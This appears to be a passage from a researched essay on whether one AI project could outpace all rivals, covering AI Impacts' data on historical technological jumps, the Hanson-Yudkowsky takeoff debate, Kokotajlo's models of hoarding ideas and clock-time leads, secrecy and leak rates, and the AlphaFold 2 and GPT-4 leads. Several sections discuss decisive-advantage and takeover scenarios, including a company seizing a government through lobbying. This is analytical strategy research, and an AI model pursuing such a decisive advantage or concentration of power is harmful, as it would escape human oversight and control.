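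Selection distorts the record of leads in the other direction. Bostrom's six gaps all come from technologies that both superpowers wanted and eventually built. A technology that one side finished and the other abandoned, such as the Moon landing, has no second date and so is left out of the calculation. Someone who looked only at the completed pairs would conclude that a determined rival always catches up within about five years.

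## How often does technology jump ahead of its trend?

The atomic bomb and the flight of Apollo 8 both far exceeded earlier trends, but two famous cases can't show how common such leaps are. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for more of them, hoping to learn how likely AI was to produce one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects their results.

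The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of graphs with sudden steps, and offered the public between $50 and $500 for a strong example, according to Discover magazine. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as the longest bridge span or the pounds of cotton that one worker could clean in a day, and ended up with 38 trends.

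They measured each jump in years of earlier progress, counting doublings where a trend grew by a percentage. Explosives are an example. The usual measure of an explosive is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the year 800, and the best explosive of 1942 scored 1.85. That is 1.9 doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 605 years. The plutonium bomb of 1945 scored about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. Going from 1.85 to 4,500 takes 11.25 doublings, and

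11.25 × 605 years ≈ 6,800 years.

Subtracting the three years since 1942 hardly changes this, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds the result to 7,000 years. A straight line through the same two early points would put the bomb 3.8 million years ahead. When a record could fit either a straight line or percentage growth, AI Impacts leaned towards percentage growth, which usually makes very large jumps come out smaller.

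Grace also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. For example, argon flash lamps were about 1,000 years ahead of the trend in light intensity in 1943, but Grace did not count this jump as robust because there was too little earlier data.

### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from trends too unclear for a firm judgement.

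| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
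| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

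Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one large robust jump. On average, about one new record in seventy was such a jump, and these jumps made up 14 per cent of the progress in a trend.

People had suggested most of these trends because they seemed to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a rough upper limit for technology in general. A rougher count across 50 technologies, which were not chosen for suspected jumps, suggests a figure closer to 8 per cent. Four of the ten events also come from measures of how fast something can cross the Atlantic, so the sample is not varied.

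Some of the records are also very sparse. Djoser's pyramid was 62.5 metres high, but the trend before it consists of only two structures, five and thirteen metres high, built thousands of years apart. Grace expected many details to be wrong, though she would be surprised if more careful work added or removed more than three of the ten events.

### How much depends on the choice of trend

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the largest warships of the Royal Navy. This substitute is reasonable because the largest ship in the world three years earlier had been only slightly bigger than the biggest warship. If warships grew by a steady percentage, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in carrying capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

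But the growth of warships was itself speeding up. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), a hyperbola fits their carrying capacity well:

tonnage = 1 ÷ (c × year + d)^(1/3),

where c and d are constants that make the bracket shrink towards zero. It reaches zero in about 1869, at which point the formula implies an infinitely large ship. Measured against curves like this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

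This objection is weaker than it looks. The curve reaches infinity in 1869, so no ship from 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it, however large. The curve also stopped fitting shortly afterwards, since nobody built a longer ship until 1899. Still, it shows why an ambitious shipbuilder of the 1850s might have expected enormous ships soon.

Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, credits the *Great Eastern* with a discontinuity of 41 years. This figure is closer to a clock-time lead, because he counts the years until someone launched a longer ship. He also found that the choice of scale greatly affected the size of jumps in the time people took to travel round the world. The first trip by aeroplane, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend if each day saved counts equally, and about 40 years ahead if each halving of the time does. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was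 one year ahead on the first scale and 27 on the second. Counting halvings makes more sense here, because a straight-line trend in days eventually predicts negative travel times. The bomb would remain a huge jump on any sensible trend, but a jump of ten or twenty years can disappear if the trend is drawn differently.

### Thresholds

A technology can improve steadily for years without affecting a record because it can't yet do what the record measures. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a nonstop crossing meant flying some 1,600 miles, which no aeroplane managed until 1919. The transatlantic record then jumped by all the speed aeroplanes had gained in the meantime. John Alcock and Arthur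 Brown flew across in about 16 hours in a converted bomber, at around four times the speed of the best liner.

This jump did not depend on any single project. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize, and several teams were preparing to fly in 1919. If Alcock and Brown had crashed, another crew would probably have made nearly the same jump a little later.

The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold, and in this case physics set the minimum size of the jump. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so a longer range requires a higher speed. On a flat Earth without air, a missile fired at the best angle for a distance R has a ground speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing therefore needs about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier crossing in AI Impacts' data was by an aircraft at 288 knots. Anyone following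 the growth in rocket range could have predicted that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump as soon as a missile could make the trip.

Governments built these missiles through focused projects, which no company would have done. But the Soviet Union was only about 15 months ahead, so without its project, the American project would have made the same jump slightly later.

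The Atlantic telegraph also had to cross a threshold of distance, since telegraphs already worked on land. Until 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship and took over a week. The first cable was so slow that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours, and a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts how one engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the weak signals and destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages. The first lasting link, in 1866, was so much faster than the first cable that it made a second jump of over a thousand years ahead of the trend.

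The American businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable, put in his own money, and kept raising more after the public had lost confidence. Grace thinks he might have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years. He had little influence on the size of the jump, which came from the difference in speed between electricity and a steamship.

### New physics

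Nuclear weapons jumped so far ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical reactions, and engineers have nothing in between to use, as Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. The Manhattan Project probably brought the bomb forward by years, but the first bomb would have been thousands of years ahead of the trend whoever built it.

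A common explanation for the leap is that a bomb needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, so nobody could have started with a weak one. Grace thinks this explains very little. Scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the first explosion, so even if they had built steadily stronger bombs over that time, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the bomb arrived so abruptly because it was already worth building on a huge scale by the time anyone realised it was possible. With most technologies, people can see that something is possible while it is still too expensive, and wait until it becomes affordable.

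Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. For mercury, the first one discovered, that temperature is 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record temperature then rose by about 0.4 degrees a year for decades, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller switched from metal alloys to oxides in 1983, and in 1986 they found a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 kelvin. This surprised theorists but was not far above the trend. The large jump came in 1987, when other researchers found a related ceramic that superconducted above 90 kelvin.

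This is the strongest example in the list of what a small team with an unfashionable idea can achieve. Bednorz and Müller opened up the field without a crash programme, but other researchers made the biggest improvement within about a year, so the discoverers won a Nobel Prize but did not keep their lead. The discovery's effect on the pace of research lasted longer, with the record temperature rising by an average of 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

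### Building more than anyone needs

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. Its owners ran it across the Atlantic instead, where its first voyage took in $120,000 rather than the $700,000 they had expected. The ship lost money for years before a new owner used it to lay the second telegraph cable. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells to a height of about 42 kilometres, compared with the previous record of about 17. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels, and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that armies could have built such a gun much earlier but had no good reason to.

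These are the clearest examples of a single project causing a jump. Without Brunel, people would probably have waited decades for a ship that size, and if Germany hadn't planned to frighten the people of Paris, shells might not have flown so high for years. The pyramids fit the same pattern. A project can set a record that stands for centuries simply because nobody else wants to pay to beat it. Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres within about a century of Djoser's pyramid, and nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

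The George Washington Bridge was more useful. Its main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record, partly because its designer relied on an unconfirmed theory that a long deck's weight would help steady it, so it would need less stiffening. The crossing between New York and New Jersey was also unusually valuable, and the bridge became the busiest in the world for motor vehicles. Apparently, a good idea and an unusually valuable use can together produce a jump without the discovery of a new physical phenomenon.

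Focused projects built nearly everything in the table, but most of them did not determine the size of the jump. Physics determined the size of the nuclear jump, and the missile needed at least enough range to reach its target. The *Great Eastern* ranks above the missile by acceleration, though it was much less useful.

### Single features and overall performance

AI Impacts separated measures of a product's features from measures of how well it does its main job. A ship's size is a feature, while the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is close to the whole purpose of a cotton gin. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting unclear ones, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The six trends that measured how well products did their main job had only two discontinuities in total, neither of them large.

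The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because features are easier to measure than usefulness and one tall building can count as a jump in several height trends. But the same pattern appears within individual technologies. The telegraph made an enormous difference to short messages. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of even ten years since 1840 in a broader measure, the capacity of a link multiplied by its length. A later note on the page warns of uncorrected errors but says they probably don't change this conclusion. American deaths from syphilis were already falling before penicillin, which caused no jump ahead of that trend. Penicillin seems to have been hardly more effective than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take.

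Even the atomic bomb looks less remarkable when measured by explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,400 per ton in 1920. Ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, cost about $5,600 for the same energy. An early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is divided among the nine bombs built by the end of 1946. This evidence is weak, because the cost of a single bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral questioning the pilot just before take-off, and the figures for conventional explosives exclude the rest of the bomb. The comparison also ignores delivery, and one aircraft could now do what had previously taken a fleet.

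Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, offers two reasons why progress might be smoother on the measures people care about most. First, people search hard for improvements to those measures and usually find plenty of small ones. Second, a project that is a superb investment this year was probably a good investment last year, so somebody would have made it then. The atomic bomb doesn't fit the second reason well, because a few years earlier hardly anyone knew they could invest in one.

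For AI, a score on a single benchmark is more like a feature, and the useful work a system does per dollar is closer to what buyers want. A developer that spent ten times as much as usual on one model might make a striking jump in ability without getting more ability per dollar. Rivals with similar budgets could then spend as much. A new method that achieved the same ability at a tenth of the cost would be more unusual, and more valuable to keep secret.

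### The two AI trends

AI Impacts tested only two trends in AI, and neither covers language models. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 rose so smoothly that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stands out. The other trend was the error rate in ImageNet, a contest to label photographs. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012 and drew many researchers into the field, was only a few years ahead of that trend.

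The second result is less informative than it seems. The winning programs left the right label out of their five guesses for 28.2 per cent of images in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. On a straight-line trend of 2.4 points a year, a perfect program in 2012 would have been just under ten years ahead, so no program could have passed AI Impacts' test for even a moderate jump on that scale. AI Impacts also tried other scales, but two years of data are very little for estimating a trend.

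Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to whether AI will jump ahead of its trend. Yudkowsky has compared an AI that becomes able to improve itself to a pile of uranium that reaches critical mass and suddenly starts a chain reaction. Grace observes that this comparison is about how one pile behaves, not the history of explosives. The historical jump in explosive power came from a new source of energy, and she sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

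Thresholds like the one aeroplanes crossed are easier to imagine for AI. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the job 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish 90 per cent of the time. An employer who needs nine jobs in ten to succeed could not use the first system but could suddenly start relying on the second. Rivals improving at a similar rate would cross the same threshold soon afterwards, just as several aeroplane crews were ready to fly the Atlantic in 1919.

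A jump may also be a sign that faster progress will follow. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a developer that jumps ahead might be the first to benefit from a faster pace, but its competitors would benefit too unless it could keep the cause to itself.

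The study's ten-year cut-off is better suited to ships and bridges than to AI. Ten years ago, the best language models could barely write a coherent paragraph. A company that jumped one year ahead of the trend today would not appear in AI Impacts' list, even if that year mattered a great deal.

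## Must a project out-research everyone else to pull ahead?

A developer that jumps ahead and keeps the cause secret still has to compete with everything its rivals discover. Sceptics have long argued that this rules out a runaway winner, because no single project does more than a fraction of the world's research. The dispute goes back to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their shared blog about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. They debated the question again on stage at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is slang for the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky expected.

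### A few deep insights or many small improvements

Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find the insights needed to build an AI that improves itself, and that this could be decisive. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argues from human evolution that large gains in intelligence may not require ever larger amounts of work, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. People have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, but an AI system could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

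Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a scenario he rejects, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in AI design. Hanson gave his reasons on Overcoming Bias in 2014, in a response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which requires many separate skills, or modules. A system that beats people across the board would need thousands of good modules, far more than one project could write. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He compares the scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and imagining a blacksmith who forges an "industry" and threatens the town with it, when industry actually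 took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson asked how one project could improve software faster than everyone else combined, when they were already trying hard and selling one another the results.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson added that the scenario combines three rare things: a very sudden advance, a technology that improves many kinds of abilities, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would make sudden progress. If each of the three had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three happening together would be one in a thousand, but it would rise to one in a hundred if the first two always occurred together.

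Modern AI fits neither account well. One training procedure produces many abilities at once, so developers do not write thousands of modules by hand, which favours Yudkowsky. But training takes enormous computers, and its methods came from many groups reading one another's papers. Hanson observed that most new software ideas have to wait for cheaper hardware, which describes neural networks rather well. He also thought that software might take centuries to rival people, which now looks far too slow.

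*Foom & Doom 1* offers a newer version of the idea that a small team could pull ahead with a decisive insight. It argues that some future kind of AI, different from today's language models, might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 0 to 30 person-years of research, at most three years' work for ten people. The forecast *AI 2027*, by contrast, assumes millions of person-years. One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. *Foom & Doom 1* concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go unnoticed for years after they become possible, but says some do, such as wheeled suitcases.

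Bostrom's argument for a single winner depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If the runner-up is six months behind and the takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before the runner-up starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for nearly the whole decade. Bostrom thought a takeoff of hours to a few years was more likely than one of decades, so he expected one project to end up in charge unless the projects joined forces first.

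In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano expects AI to bring fast change that is spread across the economy. He argues that a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so somebody will build it first, and it will already transform the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts this in terms of the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double in four years before it ever doubles in one. If he is right, the leading project's rivals would have powerful AI too.

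### How a project can lead with 5 per cent of the research

Kokotajlo often heard the objection that a project could pull ahead only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered it in a 2019 article with a simple model in which projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones.

Suppose twenty equally good laboratories each find 50 ideas a year, and nineteen publish everything while one publishes nothing. After a year, the nineteen can use 950 ideas and the secretive one can use 1,000, so it leads the world despite doing only 5 per cent of the research. After two years it is 100 ideas ahead. If a second laboratory stops publishing, the first one's lead over it is the difference between their numbers of unpublished ideas, because both can use everything that is public.

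Kokotajlo thought a real company could hoard its ideas for several years. An AI laboratory need not reveal them by selling products, because investors will fund it at a loss, as DeepMind's parent company did. He also argued that even if AI made research ten or a hundred times as fast, leaks and spying would speed up much less, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. He noted that England's laws had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but an entire economy has more ways to leak than one company.

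Rivals could respond by sharing their ideas with one another and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo doubted this would work well for AI research, which he thought depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that managed it would in effect be another project that might take the lead.

### The same ideas, less time

A few months after writing the article, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused an idea lead with a clock-time lead. The two are related by

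clock-time lead = idea lead ÷ number of ideas the rivals gain per year.

A project that is 30 ideas ahead of rivals who gain 100 ideas a year has a lead of 0.3 years, or nearly four months. If the rivals start gaining 1,000 ideas a year, being 30 ideas ahead is a lead of only 11 days.

The original argument began with Kokotajlo's belief that, since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough. Leads of up to three years are fairly common in technology, so a company would only have to keep the lead it already had.

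But as progress speeds up, keeping a three-year lead takes more ideas. Suppose the field gains 100 ideas a year at the old pace, so a three-year lead is 300 ideas and a 30-year lead is 3,000. If the field speeds up tenfold, the company's 300 ideas are worth only about four months, and it needs 3,000 to stay three years ahead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says this tenfold increase is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

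A project's lead in time survives a general speed-up if no project shares anything and all follow the same path. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Suppose every project doubles its ideas each year, and the leader has 200 while a rival one year behind has 100. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The leader's advantage in ideas has grown from 100 to 800, but the rival is still one year behind.

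Most of a project's ideas come from outside. Kokotajlo considers a leader that finds 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, which also helps the runner-up. Suppose that each year both projects take up 90 public ideas, and that the leader adds 10 of its own and the runner-up 9. The leader starts 300 ideas ahead, a lead of about three years. If all research then speeds up tenfold, the leader is 310 ideas ahead a year later, but the runner-up now gains 990 a year and would need less than four months to reach the leader's current total.

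A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate others might depend on the idea lead instead. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model a bit janky. If the reader is right, a general speed-up does not weaken the leader, who still has the same 30 secret ideas. But most ways of using a lead take time. A company cannot build factories, sign up customers or carry out long safety tests in 11 days, however good its ideas are.

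Kokotajlo thinks one company could win. He guesses that having 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Christiano agrees that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but finds this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over a government through lobbying, without fighting it.

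### How long ideas stay secret

An idea kept secret loses its value when someone else discovers it independently, but this happens less often than famous cases such as calculus and the telephone suggest. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where teams usually deposit each finished protein model in a shared database before publishing it, more than one team had solved 2.9 per cent of proteins at about the same time.

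Clancy then asks what happens if a scientist drops an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. During the Cold War, ideas did stay on one side for that long. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when contact with Soviet colleagues opened up, and he found that they had done a lot of work on such problems.

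Rivals find the most promising ideas much sooner, because more people look for them. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent a year, only 12 per cent of secrets last 20 years, and half are rediscovered within seven. The chance is probably higher in AI, where large companies pursue the same goals with huge budgets. Clancy concludes that ideas are least likely to be rediscovered when nobody sees their importance in advance. That favours a small team with an unfashionable approach.

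These rates apply to ideas that nobody has announced. A company that releases a far better model shows its rivals that a better method exists, and they will search harder for it, just as the Soviet Union sped up its atomic bomb program after Hiroshima.

Rivals can also learn a secret from the project itself. Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds longer delays in citations, most commonly 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. The results are compatible because a firm usually hears of an idea well before it builds on it and cites it.

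Copying takes time even for a rival that knows what to copy. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a survey of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent as long, from research to product launch. At that rate, if a firm begins a four-year project and a rival hears about it after 18 months and starts copying at once, the rival needs 2.8 years and finishes less than four months behind.

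Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40 per cent as long as the original development or longer than it. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. In many of these cases the inventor had know-how, practical knowledge from long experience that no patent reveals. Patents did little to stop imitators. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that rivals had copied about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years.

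Know-how spreads mainly through people. According to *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988), engineers often can't find what they need in print, and the people most likely to know it work for competitors, so engineers have good reason to ask them. People also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. If 200 researchers know a training method and a tenth of them leave each year, twenty people a year take it with them. Even those who refuse to reveal the method know which approaches failed, and can save a new employer months by steering it away from them.

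### What a leaky hoard is worth

These delays limit what hoarding can achieve. Suppose a leader makes a share s of the field's discoveries and keeps each one secret for a time τ (tau), while its rivals share everything with one another. The leader's hoard then consists of whatever it discovered during the last τ. Its rivals gain ideas at the full rate of the field, since they learn the leader's old secrets as well as one another's new results. So

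clock-time lead = s × τ.

| Leader's share of discoveries | Secrets last 6 months | Secrets last 12 months | Secrets last 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 30 per cent | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 50 per cent | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Even a project that did half the world's research would have to keep its findings secret for at least two years to get a year ahead this way. If its rivals also keep their findings secret, its lead over each of them is smaller.

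The pace of research does not appear in the formula. If the field speeds up tenfold while secrets still last a year, the leader's clock-time lead at first falls to a tenth, because its stock of secret discoveries is still the old size. If the leader keeps making the same share of discoveries, that stock grows tenfold over the following year and the lead recovers. But if leaks speed up as much as research does, the lead shrinks permanently, so Kokotajlo's point about leaks still matters after his correction.

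The formula also treats all ideas as equally valuable. If one secret matters more than everything else put together, the leader stays ahead for as long as that secret lasts. A project with such a secret that makes 10 per cent of the discoveries, and whose secrets last a year, would lead by twelve months instead of five weeks. Part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson is about which case is closer to the truth.

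### The price of secrecy

A project that keeps its innovations secret gives up revenue it could earn by selling them and spend on further research. Hanson thinks this is a serious handicap for any project that tries to isolate itself. Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observes that AI researchers like to publish because it shows other employers what they can do. The most talented young researchers have the most to gain from this, so a secretive laboratory may have to pay them more or do without them.

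Companies lose less by publishing their ideas than one might expect. Rivals need time to put an idea to use, so its originator has a short monopoly even if the idea is free to all. A company can also profit from owning something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore. Even if competitors copy the technique, the company still earns more from its own mines. Similarly, if an AI method works best on a very large computer, the company with the most chips could gain the most from it even after giving it away.

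Openness makes the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, Bostrom writes, developers will differ mainly in compute and data. He worries that a leader in such a race could not pause for six months to make its system safe without losing its lead, and that among many close rivals at least one would probably continue without safeguards.

Openness also changes which kind of team is likely to win. In a completely closed field, every team has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, and Bostrom expects a team's chances to rise more than in proportion to its size. Suppose one team is twice as large as its only rival and makes discoveries twice as fast, though at random times. If AGI needs ten discoveries and neither team shares anything, the larger team reaches AGI first about 94 per cent of the time. If the field has already published nine of the ten, the larger team's chance falls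 to 67 per cent. Small teams therefore benefit most from other people's openness. A small team's best strategy may be to read all the published research without publishing its own, for as long as larger laboratories keep publishing.

### Chips, harder ideas and the ability to copy

Kokotajlo's model leaves out compute. If two companies have the same ideas but one has ten times as many chips, that company has an advantage because it can train larger models and run more experiments. It will probably also make a larger share of the field's discoveries, so an advantage in chips can become an advantage in ideas. The measured gaps between AI models reflect both advantages. Kokotajlo's original model also left out the possibility that having more ideas helps a project find new ones faster, which matters most if AI systems take over the research.

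The model also assumes that new ideas are no harder to find than old ones. If they get harder, a lead in ideas can shrink while the lead in time stays the same. Suppose every project works in secret along the same path, and the number of ideas it has found is 100 times the square root of the years it has been working. After four years the leader has 200 ideas, and a rival that started a year later has 173. Twelve years later, they have 400 and 387. The rival is still one year behind, but the leader's advantage has fallen from 27 ideas to 13. In a mature field, a one-year lead may therefore mean only a slightly better product.

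A reader of Kokotajlo's review pointed out that each ability has its own easy discoveries, so progress is quick when researchers first take it up and slows later. Companies that start with different abilities may therefore lead in different things. One might be far ahead in writing software while another leads in robotics, making it hard to say which is ahead overall.

Projects also differ in how well they can use what others publish. Mansfield found that firms and countries that spend heavily on research are quicker to adopt other people's inventions. Economists call this absorptive capacity, and Bostrom gives it as one reason firms do original research even when they can't keep the results to themselves. A published training method is of little use to a group that lacks the engineers to make it work or the chips to run it. The method may therefore close the gaps among the few companies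 that can apply it within weeks, while everyone else falls further behind.

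## Has any AI project outrun the rest of the field?

Two AI projects have clearly pulled ahead of everyone else working on the same problem. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any rival system. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the strongest language model for nearly a year.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists have long wanted to calculate it from the protein's sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and teams predict the shapes. The main score runs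 from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that a prediction puts in the right place. Scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

On the hardest proteins, those that resemble nothing already measured, the best team's median score stayed at roughly 30 to 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind first entered in 2018 and scored just under 60. Two years later AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all of them. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second, a long way behind. CASP ranks teams by adding up how far each one beats the average, and on that measure AlphaFold 2 won by 244 to 91. DeepMind's paper in *Nature* gives a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. (An atom is one or two ångströms across.)

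The size of the discontinuity depends on which trend one extends. If the decade to 2016 brought ten points of progress, or one a year, AlphaFold 2's gain of about 28 points over its predecessor put it 26 years ahead of that trend. But the first AlphaFold had just gained nearly 20 points in two years, and at that pace AlphaFold 2 was only about one year ahead. DeepMind made both jumps, so the longer trend is the better guide to how fast the field was progressing without it.

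AlphaFold 2's lead came from its ideas and from a full-time team with professional engineers, not from compute. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores of Google's own AI chips, which a well-funded university could have rented, and the training data came from a public archive. When two parts of a protein touch, mutations in one tend to go along with mutations in the other, so comparing related proteins shows which parts are close together. Earlier systems worked out these distances first and then used a separate program to fold the chain. AlphaFold 2 used a single network to produce the finished shape, and it fed its predictions back into the network to improve them.

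DeepMind described the method only briefly at the contest's conference in December 2020. Baker's group worked from those hints and in June 2021 released RoseTTAFold, which was much better than its own earlier system but not as good as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method and code that July. By mid-2022 a separate team had trained a copy, OpenFold, to about the same accuracy. Rivals needed a little over six months to get close and about a year and a half to match it. What DeepMind disclosed helped them a great deal, and nobody knows how long they would have needed without it.

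AlphaFold 2 probably also brought accurate predictions forward by some years, but there is no reliable way to measure this, because even the runner-up in 2020 had adopted methods like those of the first AlphaFold, so its score partly reflects DeepMind's influence. The field was also small, and DeepMind was competing with academic groups that had neither its money nor its engineers, much as the Manhattan Project had no commercial rivals.

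### GPT-4's year in front

GPT-4 had much richer competition. According to Epoch AI, it led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. As of June 2026, no later model had held the top place for a hundred days. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it, so the company had the technology well before the public did.

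This lead depended heavily on compute. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, the best-known downloadable model in the summer of 2023, took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 1/26 as much as GPT-4, and Epoch AI scores it 13 points lower than GPT-4. But chips can't be the whole explanation, because Google had plenty of them and had invented the type of neural network that GPT-4 used. OpenAI committed to a single enormous language model earlier than Google did, and it had spent years learning how to train one.

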